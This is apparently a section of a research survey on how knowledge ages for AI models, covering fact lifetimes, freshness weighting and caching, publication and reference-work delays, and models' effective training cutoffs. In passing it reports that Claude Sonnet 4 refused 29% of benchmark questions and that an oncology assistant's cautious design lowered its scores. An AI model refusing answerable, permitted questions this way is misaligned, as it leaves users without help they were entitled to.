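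The true medians probably lie between the two median columns. The observed medians appear to count facts that are still current as if they had expired when last seen, which makes lifetimes look too short. The published formula for the fit makes lifetimes look too long, because it adds a term each time a fact is confirmed and so counts the same stretch of survival more than once.

The Weibull curves fitted to the Wikipedia groups all had a shape parameter below 1, meaning that text becomes less likely to change the longer it has stood. Under the curve for lead sentences, a sentence that has stood for 1,000 days is about one-twentieth as likely to change on a given day as one that has stood for 10. A log-normal curve fitted every group better, but Karhade kept the Weibull because its shape parameter is easy to interpret. In a separate simulated dataset, the chance of change under the log-normal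 curve also fell with age after an early peak.

These lifetimes reflect changes in wording as well as changes in facts. An editor who rewrites the opening of the article on the speed of light can end a sentence's lifetime even though the sentence was still true. An assistant that retrieved the old version would often still give a correct answer.

The patient data are also limited because they are synthetic. Synthea, a program that generates realistic health records, produced all 1,163 patients, so the fitted lifetimes partly reflect how the program schedules visits and tests. The group containing blood pressure and medications had a median lifetime of 365 days, which looks more like the interval between yearly check-ups than the rate at which blood pressure changes. Permanent conditions had a median of 7,723 days, and some blood counts had a median of one day. Nine of the ten groups had a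 shape below 1. The exception was chemotherapy drugs at 1.48, which makes sense for treatments that end on a schedule.

### What one decay rate does to search results

Some retrieval systems multiply each document's similarity score by a freshness weight that shrinks with age at the same rate for every document. Karhade gives the example of a melanoma patient with a genetic mutation recorded 160 days ago and blood pressure readings a little over 100 days old. With a single scale of 90 days, the mutation gets a weight of 0.17 and the readings get 0.31, even though the mutation is still true and the readings are long out of date. When each type of record has its own scale, the mutation's weight is 0.95 and the readings' weights are practically zero.

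Karhade ran the test on 118,247 simulated facts with four built-in patterns of change, not on Wikipedia or the Synthea patients. The test used 200 queries and scored, from 0 to 1, how well current facts filled the top five results. Search without time weighting scored 0.274. Uniform decay scored 0.015, about one-eighteenth as much. Separate decay rates for each type of fact, adjusted for setting and individual, scored 0.260.

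The test shows that a badly matched decay rate can ruin a search, but not that a well-matched one helps. Separate rates did slightly better on some measures and clearly worse on the rank of the first correct result. The loss from uniform decay depends on the rate, because a slow enough rate would barely change the similarity ranking. The simulation also used exact matching on the type of fact instead of real similarity search.

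### Half-lives for cached answers

An assistant can also use lifetimes to decide when it can repeat an old answer. Some assistants keep a cache of past answers and reuse one when a similar question comes in, which saves a web search and a call to the model. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) presents FreshCache, a cache that also estimates whether the stored answer has gone stale.

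In one study, researchers sorted 8,072 questions into five classes by how fast the answers tend to change. They fetched the web pages behind each question, then fetched them again after about one hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and seven days. They fitted a half-life for each class from the share of pages that had changed, except for the real-time class, where they assumed a half-life of 30 seconds.

| Class | Example | Half-life of the pages | Oldest answer the cache may reuse |
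|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | Historical facts | 22 days | 2.2 days |
| Slow | Company policies | 16 days | 1.6 days |
| Medium | Financial news | 15 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Fast | Live scores, prices | 3 hours | 18 minutes |
| Real-time | Traffic, weather | 30 seconds (assumed) | Never reused |

The last column follows from FreshCache's rule for serving a stored answer. The stored question must be similar enough to the new one and mention the same people, places and products, and the estimated chance that the answer is stale must be 10% or less. FreshCache calculates this chance as 1 − 2^(−1.5t/H) for an answer of age t and a half-life of H. The factor of 1.5 is a fixed allowance for answers going stale faster than single pages. If an answer doesn't meet these conditions, the cache can still have the model write a new one, reusing the stored list of links if its estimated risk is 20% or less,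 or the stored text of a page if its estimated risk is 35% or less.

After 24 hours, this rule avoided 98% of searches, and the underlying pages had changed for 3.3% of the reused items. A cache that relied on similarity and fixed expiry times avoided 72% of searches, and 14.9% of the reused items were stale. A small neural network that also used the website and the type of answer avoided 97% of searches, with a stale share of 0.1%.

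Several details weaken these results. The rule with guessed half-lives was 2.2% stale at 24 hours, which was better than the rule with fitted ones, although it did worse at one hour. The researchers had fitted the half-lives for this test on changes in the first hour, and they concede that one exponential rate can't capture both fast and slow changes. The reported counts also don't fully match the rule. A day-old list of links for a medium question has an estimated risk of 74%, far above the 20% limit, yet the researchers report 7,582 medium questions answered from stored lists at 24 hours.

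The neural network also performed poorly on other datasets. On EvolvingQA, an outside set of questions with changing answers, 29.2% of the answers it reused were wrong because they were out of date. On DailyQA, which covers news, sport and finance, it reused almost no answers.

Pages that block crawlers distort half-life estimates. Live scoreboards and similar sites often refuse automated visitors, so the most volatile pages left no record of change. In an early version of the fit, fast questions appeared to change more slowly than medium ones. The seven-day visit corrected the order, but Mansoor and colleagues still could not measure the real-time class. As with guidelines that nobody monitors, the missing items are the ones that change soonest, so a corpus manager who estimates change rates only from successful downloads will tend to overestimate lifetimes.

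A changed page often leaves the answer intact, so page changes overstate how fast answers go out of date. A small language model judged 396 detected changes and decided that 34.3% would have made the stored answer wrong. The share was 67.0% for real-time questions and 4.5% for timeless ones, though the timeless figure is based on one change out of 22. If that rate holds, the 22-day half-life of the timeless pages corresponds to a half-life of well over a year for their answers.

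### Law and software

Legal texts change in small pieces over a long time. According to *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of legal question answering in Thai, most Thai court decisions cite at least one section of law that has since changed. Supreme Court decisions from the 2020s are the only group in which more than 80% still match the current text. One amended section is enough to count against a decision, much like the strict rule under which one expired recommendation makes a whole guideline out of date. Of the acts in the study, 567 (55%) amended or repealed existing statutes.

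*VersionRAG* (2025) compared versions of British legislation that were years apart and found that the median pair differed in 21.4% of its lines. A single amendment can change much less. One to the Localism Act 2011 changed four of the 351 lines in part of a schedule, so an outdated copy would look almost identical to the current one. The United States Code grew by about 2,700 words a day between October 2008 and March 2010, according to *A Mathematical Approach to the Study of the United States Code* (2010), but net growth doesn't measure how much existing text lawmakers replaced.

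Software documentation can go out of date without being edited, because the code it describes changes. *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation* (2022) tracked outdated references to code in the documentation of popular projects and Google projects. Maintainers most often resolved the mismatch by changing the code again, and less often by updating or deleting the document. A page's last edit date is therefore a poor guide to whether it is correct, since the page can become wrong and then right again while its text stays the same.

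## How long new evidence takes to reach an assistant's sources

Some documents are already behind the evidence when they are published, so an assistant that copies them promptly is still out of date. A new medical finding often goes through several steps before it can appear in an assistant's answer. Researchers publish a trial, reviewers pool it with earlier ones, editors revise a guideline or reference work, and software copies the revised text into the assistant's index. Researchers have timed the steps up to the reference work, but most of the public information about the last step comes from the companies that sell the assistants.

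A finding can also skip steps. Editors read important trials without waiting for a review, and some assistants retrieve journal articles directly. Adding up the delays below would therefore overstate the wait for many findings.

### From the last search to a published review

The delay starts before a trial is published. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* (Beller, Chen and colleagues, 2013) cites a study in which the median trial took 23 months from completion to publication. A systematic review then misses any trial published after its last literature search.

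In Shojania's research on reviews from 1995 to 2005, the median time from a review's last literature search to its indexing in a database was 1.4 years, and a quarter of the reviews took two years or more. The median time from last search to publication was 0.6 years for Cochrane reviews, 1.1 years for technical reports and 1.3 years for journal reviews.

Later samples show shorter delays. Beller and colleagues sampled 300 treatment reviews published from 2009 to 2011 in core clinical journals. The median time from last search to publication was 8.0 months, compared with about 14 months in a 2008 study, though about one review in ten took more than 18 months. Among reviews with a known acceptance date, the median time from search to acceptance was 5.1 months, so writing and peer review seem to account for more of the delay than production.

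The search date shows how current a review is, but abstracts often omit it. Beller and colleagues found it in 90% of the full texts and only 47% of the abstracts. An assistant that retrieved only the abstract would have had no search date for about half of these reviews.

Cochrane's lead may not have lasted. Letelier, Neumann and colleagues measured 203 reviews from 2008 in *How current are systematic reviews at the time of publication?* and found a mean delay from last search to publication of 341 days for Cochrane reviews and 332 for others. Thirty percent of the reviews took more than a year, and the slowest took over four. These figures may look worse than Beller's because a few very slow reviews raise a mean more than a median.

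Delays are longer in some other fields. *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* gives a median delay of 20 months for the Collaboration's reviews, which cover social policy, education and crime.

Cochrane now requires review authors to search for evidence within 12 months of publication, and prefers a search within six. It is unclear whether they comply, because existing data on the delay are "largely outdated", according to *Publication lag in interventional, RCT-based meta-analyses within top-tier general medical journals* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team plans to measure the lag in 250 to 300 reviews published from 2023 to 2025 by Cochrane and four leading journals.

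A long gap matters only if important evidence appears during it, as it did for seven of Shojania's 100 reviews. *Extracorporeal Shock Wave Therapy for Wound Management*, a 2026 review, lists the earlier reviews on its topic and counts the clinical studies that came out between each one's last search and its publication.

### From publication to a reference work

Several AI assistants answer from online reference works that doctors used before such assistants existed, including UpToDate and DynaMed. Their answers can be no more current than the editors' latest revision.

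Banzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2011), in *Speed of updating online evidence based point of care summaries*, timed how quickly five of these summaries took up new evidence. They collected 128 newly published systematic reviews between April and December 2009, about half from the Cochrane Library and half from journals that select important new research. Each month they checked whether each summary cited each review in at least one chapter. They then used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the time to first citation.

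After nine months, DynaMed had cited 87% of the reviews, and each of the other four sources had cited less than half. Compared with DynaMed, the hazard ratio for citation was 0.22 for EBM Guidelines and 0.03 for Clinical Evidence, where a lower ratio means slower uptake. If those ratios held throughout the nine months, 64% of the reviews (0.13^0.22) would still be uncited at EBM Guidelines and 94% (0.13^0.03) at Clinical Evidence.

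A citation shows that an editor added the review to a chapter, but the advice may not have changed. Editors who cite quickly may also weigh the evidence less carefully, and Banzi and colleagues called for more research on whether quick citation goes along with sound use of the evidence.

Jeffery and colleagues (2012), in *How Current Are Leading Evidence-Based Medical Textbooks?*, compared the advice in four textbooks with newer research. They chose 200 topics that all four covered and, for each topic, saved the pages from all four at the same time, between July and November 2011. They then searched PLUS, a McMaster University database of studies that staff have checked for sound methods and doctors have rated for relevance. They counted a textbook's topic as potentially out of date if at least one newer trial or review of a treatment differed from its advice.

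| Product | Topics with newer evidence that differed | Mean days since last update | Newer articles per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaMed | 23% | 170 | 0.48 |
| UpToDate | 52% | 427 | 1.67 |
| PIER | 55% | 488 | 1.56 |
| Best Practice | 60% | 435 | 1.94 |

Dividing the number of new articles per topic by the years since the last update gives roughly 1.0 to 1.6 a year for every product, so much of DynaMed's advantage came from more recent updates.

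The researchers called a differing article only a "potential update". Suppose a new trial finds that inhaled epinephrine helps children with croup, and a textbook doesn't recommend it. The topic would count as potentially out of date even if the editors had read the trial and thought it too weak to act on. A single study rarely changes a recommendation, because a panel also weighs the earlier evidence, the harms, the costs and what patients want. The doctors who rated the articles scored only a quarter of those reporting a benefit 6 or 7 out of 7 for relevance.

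Some features of the method have the opposite effect. The search covered only treatments, so it missed new evidence on diagnosis and prognosis. The dates are also rough, because the products didn't define their update dates consistently and Jeffery and colleagues instead used the date of the newest article that a topic cited. If an editor checked a topic last week and found nothing worth adding, that date wouldn't change, so the time since the last check may be much shorter than the table suggests.

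Measuring the products against PLUS may also have favored PIER and DynaMed, whose editors already used it to update their topics. PIER still did poorly, which suggests that access to the evidence is not enough to keep a product current.

PIER also shows that a recent update date can mislead. The ASTRAL trial, published in November 2009, found that using a balloon to widen narrowed kidney arteries was harmful. PIER updated its topic on the condition in December 2009 without citing the trial. The other three products had included the trial by the time of the study and advised against the procedure.

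*Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* sampled more than 10,000 UpToDate articles every three months from 2011 to 2020 and recorded each newly cited study. Half of these studies were cited within a year of publication. The share was 75% for phase III trials, the late-stage trials that test whether a treatment works. Case reports took a median of three years to be cited.

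These figures leave out studies that UpToDate never cited. Editors cited fewer than one in ten phase III trials in half of the specialties, and the highest rate was 36%, in internal medicine. If three-quarters of those citations came within a year, only about 27% of all phase III trials in internal medicine reached UpToDate that quickly. However, many trials don't justify a change in advice, so a missing citation is weak evidence that a topic is stale.

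In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Google researchers compared versions of BMJ Best Practice, another of the four products. Its editors revised 283 of 354 American topics between December 2025 and September 2026, and a language model classified 140 of the revisions as changing the clinical content. At a constant rate, half of the topics would have such a change within about a year. The count doesn't show how old the new evidence was when editors added it.

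### What the makers of assistants promise

UpToDate Expert AI, which Wolters Kluwer launched in September 2025, answers only from UpToDate's own topics, according to the company's *UpToDate Clinical Intelligence Model*. New evidence therefore reaches it only after editors have added it to a topic. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical intelligence for the entire care continuum*, authors and specialty editors assess new studies, peer reviewers read the revised topic, another editor checks the strength of each recommendation, and the company publishes the result. Staff monitor drug news daily and check for drug shortages weekly. The company gives no typical time for a new study to get through this process. The launch announcement, carried by HIT Consultant (2025), called the product "continuously updated".

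Elsevier adds new and revised content to the library of its assistant, ClinicalKey AI, every day, according to *How often does ClinicalKey AI update its content sources?* (2026). The books change only when there is a new edition or a correction, and the drug and clinical reference material changes when editors publish new topics or practice recommendations change.

Other companies describe their updating in similar terms. Medscape says its assistant is updated continuously as new studies and guidelines appear. Dyna AI uses RAG over DynaMed's content, according to CHAI's registry entry *Dyna AI for DynaMed/DynaMedex*, and EBSCO's *DynaMed* advertises literature monitoring with daily updates. According to BMJ's *Our evidence*, new guidelines or potentially practice-changing trials can trigger a revision of its reference content at any time.

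Words like "daily" and "continuously" describe how often a company adds material, not how old the evidence is or how long it took to add a particular study. A company could truthfully advertise daily updates even if its editors took a year to revise a topic.

OpenEvidence cites journal articles directly, so a new trial need not wait for an editor to rewrite a topic. According to *Receive new evidence updates on previous questions*, OpenEvidence offers to email users "soon after" important evidence appears on something they asked about earlier. Software decides which questions need alerts, and the feature doesn't cover follow-up questions. The company also labels some references as new research, as *Why Was This Source Cited?* explains. Neither announcement gives a refresh interval for the index. Librarians at Quinnipiac University, who compared the service with UpToDate, wrote that they didn't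 know when it added new data.

*Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure* argues that automatically turning every new trial into a recommendation would be unsafe. It proposes an "evidence quarantine", in which promising findings wait until a group of doctors, pharmacists and methods experts approves, restricts or rejects them. The assistant would record the source, date and reason for each change so that staff could reverse it. Measurements of an assistant's delay should separate this deliberate wait from time lost to slow copying.

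### What independent tests have measured

Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) did the largest check of OpenEvidence's references, in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*. They gave the service 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated references and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

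The researchers did not test whether the references supported the claims in the answers. The age of the references also does not show whether an answer is current, because an answer could cite 30 papers from the past two years and still omit the one trial that reversed the advice. Detecting such an omission would require a separate list of the evidence each answer should include.

The share of references that are recent can mislead, as in Martyniuk and McNeil's comparison of OpenEvidence and UpToDate on cervical screening. In April 2026, 54% of OpenEvidence's references were from the past two years, compared with 22% of UpToDate's. But UpToDate had more recent references in total, with 16 out of 74 to OpenEvidence's seven out of 13. When they asked OpenEvidence the same question a month later, it returned 23 references. Some of that increase could reflect new material in the index, but answers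 also vary from one request to the next.

In *SentryLine* (2026), Kumar, Najpande and colleagues tested an assistant built by the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which publishes cancer guidelines. They asked it questions that set an outdated recommendation against the current one, and a language model judged 13.3% of its answers fully correct, compared with 59.3% for their own system. They describe ASCO's assistant as treating each guideline as static, but its low score doesn't measure how far its documents lagged behind new evidence. It also got only 20.0% of plain factual questions fully correct, and the researchers attribute part of the gap to its cautious design.

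Even when a source has changed, an assistant with web access may not use the new version. The Google researchers wrote 630 patient cases from the revised Best Practice topics and gave them to seven Gemini models. Without documents, the models' plans followed the updated advice 70.9% of the time on average. One round of web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, less than a third of the 15.0-point gain from giving the models the revised topic. The researchers suggest that search sometimes missed the revision or returned older sources, but the scores don't show how often each happened.

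None of these studies measures how long a newly published document takes to become available in a deployed clinical assistant. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations, found only 11 studies of the service. It notes that continuous updating makes tests from different dates hard to compare.

Banzi's design could fill the gap. Researchers could collect newly published reviews and guidelines, ask each assistant a matching question every month, and record when it first cited the new document. They would need to ask each question several times, because the references change between requests, and also ask for the document by title. An assistant that can find the document by title but never cites it in an ordinary answer has a ranking problem, which a faster refresh would not fix.

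## How knowledge stored in model weights ages

A grounded assistant can give an outdated answer even when its index contains a current document, because the model also draws on knowledge stored in its weights. That knowledge stops at the training cutoff and is skewed toward older findings, because other writers have had more time to cite, summarize and copy them. The model can therefore miss advice that appeared well before its cutoff.

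### Training cutoffs and release dates

Developers need months to train and test a model after they stop collecting text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, and OpenAI introduced the model on September 3, according to LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 as both the end of the training data and the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. Anthropic released that model on June 9, 2026, so both models were four to five months behind when they came out. The gap was about the same a year earlier. Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025 with a stated cutoff of January 2025.

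A newer model doesn't always have newer training data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same cutoff, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

The gap also grows while a model is in service. Anthropic already classes Fable 5 as a legacy model but won't retire it before June 9, 2027, more than 16 months after its cutoff. If reviews go out of date at a hazard of 0.126 a year, which roughly fits Shojania's reviews, about 5% of those that were sound at the cutoff would have an update signal by the model's release and about 16% by June 2027. These figures assume the model knows the literature as it stood in January 2026. Training text covers older work more heavily, so the real share of outdated knowledge is probably higher.

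### The effective cutoff

A model's stated cutoff is the date of its newest training text, which may be only a small part of its training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version of that source the model knows best. One model can have different effective cutoffs for Wikipedia, newspapers and the tax code.

The researchers estimated the effective cutoff from perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text word by word. Text that resembles the training data usually has low perplexity. The researchers took about 5,000 of the most-edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version, discarded the most extreme 2.5% of scores at either end, and averaged the rest by month. The month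 with the lowest average is the effective cutoff. The low point can be broad, so the cutoff is better treated as a range of dates than a single month.

The method gave the expected answer for three models trained only on the Pile, a public dataset that includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest for versions from that month. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched the versions from June 2019, almost four years earlier. A version of the Falcon model best matched Wikipedia as of about January 2020. Its developers had excluded wikipedia.org from the training data, but the data still contained Wikipedia text from other websites.

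To find out why, the researchers searched nearly four trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of public training data for copies of the same articles. New crawls of the web contained a lot of old text. Developers try to remove duplicates, but the usual methods can miss slightly different copies, so many old versions of an article remain alongside the latest. Medical advice probably has the same problem. Reprints of the Task Force's 2016 aspirin recommendation are still online, and a crawl after 2022 would collect them along with the replacement.

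van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tried a different clue. They gave models the opening words "In 1960 there", with the year varied, and noted whether the model expected a past-tense verb or a present or future one. The first year for which the past tense becomes less likely serves as the model's implied present. Across 13 models that had not yet had any training as assistants, this year was off from the true end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, or about ten months. Perplexity on Wikipedia was off by 2.71 years.

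The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, because the two methods measure different things. For OLMo2-1B, whose training data ran to December 2023, the verb-tense method gave 2023 and the perplexity method gave October 2018. Both could be right, since the model may have been trained on text from 2023 and still predict the 2018 versions of Wikipedia articles best. The perplexity date is more relevant to someone who wants to know whether a model's medical knowledge is current.

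Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's word probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary questions instead. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers kept 1,713 that nobody could have reliably answered before the events reported, roughly seven for each week. They put these to each model under test, and DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers from 0 to 2. They then used an algorithm to look for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

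Grok-4 averaged 1.67 until November 2024, the cutoff that xAI, its developer, stated, and then declined steeply. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early drop in Claude Sonnet 4 came from a first round of training that ended in 2023, followed by lighter updates. But five models from four companies had their first drop within the same eight days of February 2023. That looks more like the result of a common cause, such as a shared source of web text or a run of harder questions. Refusals also affect the scores, because the scoring treats a refusal much like ignorance, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions even in its best period.

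Asking a model for its training cutoff doesn't work well. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, two years before its knowledge dropped off. Telling a model the current date also has limits. When an instruction in van Adrichem's tests named a different current year, the year the model stated changed 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses changed only 1.7% of the time. An assistant can therefore give today's date correctly and still treat its training period as the present.

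### Tests on medical reviews

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested models on medical conclusions that had changed. They collected the abstracts of Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini turn each one into a question with one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. The resulting dataset, MedRevQA, has 16,501 questions. Two annotators checked 100 of them and found 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

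Reviewers had revisited 1,535 of the research questions at least once, and the verdict changed for 512 of them. A 2011 review, for example, found too little evidence to judge whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. The 2019 version found that they may, though the benefit could be small. The 512 questions make up a second dataset, MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked its verdicts by hand.

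A third of the repeated questions changed verdict, compared with the 3% to 9% of updated Cochrane reviews that came to different results and conclusions in the studies mentioned earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Vladika and colleagues followed each question through all its versions, up to nine. The most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict. In those cases the older verdict had become incomplete, and a doctor who relied on it would have missed a finding more often than acted on a false one.

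The researchers then asked eight models the 512 questions without giving them any documents. The table shows how often each model gave the outdated verdict, along with its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. Each model has two F1 scores, the first treating the outdated verdicts as correct and the second treating the current ones as correct.

| Model | Gave the outdated verdict | F1 against outdated verdicts | F1 against current verdicts |
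|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

Six of the eight models matched the outdated verdicts slightly better than the current ones, but this is limited evidence because most did little better than chance. Random guessing among the three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time and score about 33 on either F1 measure. With 512 questions, each percentage in the table also has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o gave the outdated verdict more often than chance would explain, but Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 gave it about as often as guessing would.

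Other evidence in the study more strongly suggests that old knowledge is to blame. The researchers read the models' explanations and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict. Many of the Cochrane reviews the models cited were a decade old. On the full set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' cutoffs fell in 2023 or later, so they could explain a drop for 2023 and 2024 but not one that began six years earlier.

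Vladika and colleagues could check the cause in OLMo 2, because its developers publish the training data. They searched that data for the title of every review in their dataset. The older the review, the more often its title appeared, almost without exception. A 2005 review had many more years than a 2021 review to accumulate citations, web summaries and follow-up studies before the developers collected the text.

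### Tests on successive guidelines

TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions that Guan and colleagues wrote from successive guidelines, better separates outdated knowledge from guessing. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible options that neither guideline supports, and "I don't know". A model that was only guessing would pick the two unsupported options, combined, about twice as often as the outdated one.

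GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time, the outdated advice 15%, and the two unsupported options 3% combined. When it chose either the current or the outdated advice, it chose the outdated advice about 18% of the time. Smaller models made more errors of both kinds. Llama 3.1 8B chose the outdated advice 25% of the time and the unsupported options 14%. Even so, the models chose the outdated option far more often than either unsupported one, so they had learned the old recommendation and were still using it.

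Accuracy declined roughly linearly with the year of the current guideline, without a sudden drop at each model's cutoff. Guan and colleagues think this may be because newer guidelines appear less often in the training data than well-established ones.

The models were also poor at identifying when advice applied. In one experiment, the researchers changed the questions to ask what the older guideline, named by its year, had recommended. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current advice. In another, they showed the models an old and a new recommendation and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether each matched the latest guideline at that time. A model that knew the history would switch its answers in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5 did so in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no consistent pattern.

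The researchers tested whether searching for documents solves the problem by connecting GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two research agents, ToolUniverse and Biomni, which can look up guidelines and papers.

| Model | Tool | Accuracy on current advice, without and with the tool | Accuracy on older advice, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 78.1% → 76.9% | 27.4% → 30.9% |
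| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 78.1% → 79.2% | 27.4% → 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 79.7% → 85.3% | 37.7% → 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 79.7% → 76.6% | 37.7% → 43.6% |

The tools' effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 14, but the largest gain was on questions about older guidelines. On current advice, which matters more to patients, the change was between −3.2 and +5.6 points. Those changes are hard to interpret, because GPT-5 without tools scored 79.7% in this experiment and 70.7% in the main one. In one failure the researchers examined, the agent had found the right guideline, but a web search also returned documents that conflicted with it, and the model answered wrongly. An outdated retrieved document can likewise override a correct answer from the weights.

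### Sudden drops and gradual declines

Other tests have found a clear drop in accuracy at the training cutoff. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 22 countries and worldwide. Accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell noticeably for events from 2023 to 2025, when the models' training data ended. GPT-4.1 (cutoff July 2024) beat GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) by 14 points overall but by only 2 points on events before 2023.

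*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* reports a similar result in medicine. The researchers tested five models on 363 multiple-choice questions, which they generated from the differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of a COVID-19 guideline from the Infectious Diseases Society of America. Accuracy rose sharply only for models whose presumed training data reached past the newer version. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B scored over 90%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B scored much lower.

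The study attributes the improvement to fresher data, not just to a larger model. Its comparison of five models doesn't quite establish this, because the two with early cutoffs were also older and weaker than the rest. The study also covered only one guideline change, and each model's cutoff falls either before or after it, so the results could not have shown a gradual decline across many years of guidelines.

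How well a model learns a recent change probably also depends on the topic. Journalists do most of their writing about an event within a few weeks, so the training data of a model trained a year later can include nearly all of it. COVID-19 treatment also drew intense attention immediately. A new edition of an ordinary guideline gathers citations over several years, so a model trained soon after it appears will have been trained mostly on text about the previous edition. If that is right, how well a model learns a change should depend on how much has been written about it, even when the change came before the cutoff.

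Software offers a good test of this because each version of a program has an exact release date, and developers change some parts while leaving others alone. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) uses 29 versions of three popular Python libraries (packages of reusable code). It divides the libraries' functions into stable ones, which are identical in every version, and evolving ones, which developers added, removed or altered. It tests whether models can choose the right function for a given version and supply its inputs correctly.

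Accuracy on stable functions was about the same for every version, but accuracy on evolving functions fell as the versions became newer. For models with cutoffs within the period covered, accuracy on evolving functions fell 4.8 points across versions released before the cutoff and another 8.3 points after it. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cutoffs later than every version in the test and still did worse on evolving functions, most of all in the newest versions.

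Cipollone and colleagues attribute the decline to how much code using each version had accumulated by the time of training. The stable functions support this explanation, because accuracy on them did not fall even though they come from the same releases, at the same distance from the cutoff. But the larger loss after the cutoff suggests that the cutoff still matters. Medical knowledge may differ from software, but the software results show how a gradual decline and a cutoff effect can occur together.

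Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 35 billion to 397 billion parameters, lost accuracy at nearly the same rate, although the larger ones started higher. Letting models reason at length before answering raised scores, but the decline remained. For GPT-5.1 on the PyTorch library, the gap between stable and evolving functions grew from 7.5 points in the oldest version to 24.8 in the newest without extended reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with it.

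Naming the required version in the prompt barely improved accuracy, while a short description of the function's purpose raised it by 10 to 20 points. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool for 16,444 of the tasks, each of which stated the version, but the model never used it. A model that doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge is unlikely to search, which is a problem for any assistant that lets the model decide when to retrieve documents.

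### How the questions affect the result

The way researchers write a test can also hide a drop at the cutoff. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average did 2.2 points better.

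The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of 400 of the papers and gave them to three of the models. This time, accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower after the cutoff. On another set of papers, three older models dropped 3.5 to 5.3 points. Rewording questions also changed the size of the drop. GPT-4o mini lost 7.6 points after its cutoff on questions taken directly from Wikipedia's record of current events, but 5.0 points when a language model had reworded them.

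To find out why, Zhang and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. They took 40 papers known to be in the training data of an OLMo 2 model. The source paper was the most influential document 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, compared with 17.5% for questions written by a language model. A reworded question seems to give the model less of a cue to recall the original text.

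Guan and colleagues also used a language model to write their questions, so rewording could have blurred a drop at the cutoff in TempoMed-Bench. But rewording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the COVID-19 researchers also generated their questions automatically and found a sharp rise. A model can also sometimes work out the answer to a mathematics problem it has never seen, but it can't deduce which drug a panel recommended last year.

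### Corrections that don't reach the training data

Publishers' official corrections to a text sometimes don't reach the datasets that developers train on. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) measured this for European Union law, Internet standards and retracted research. Most of these texts were wrong from the start, so they aren't stale in the strict sense, but they show how well later official information replaces an earlier version.

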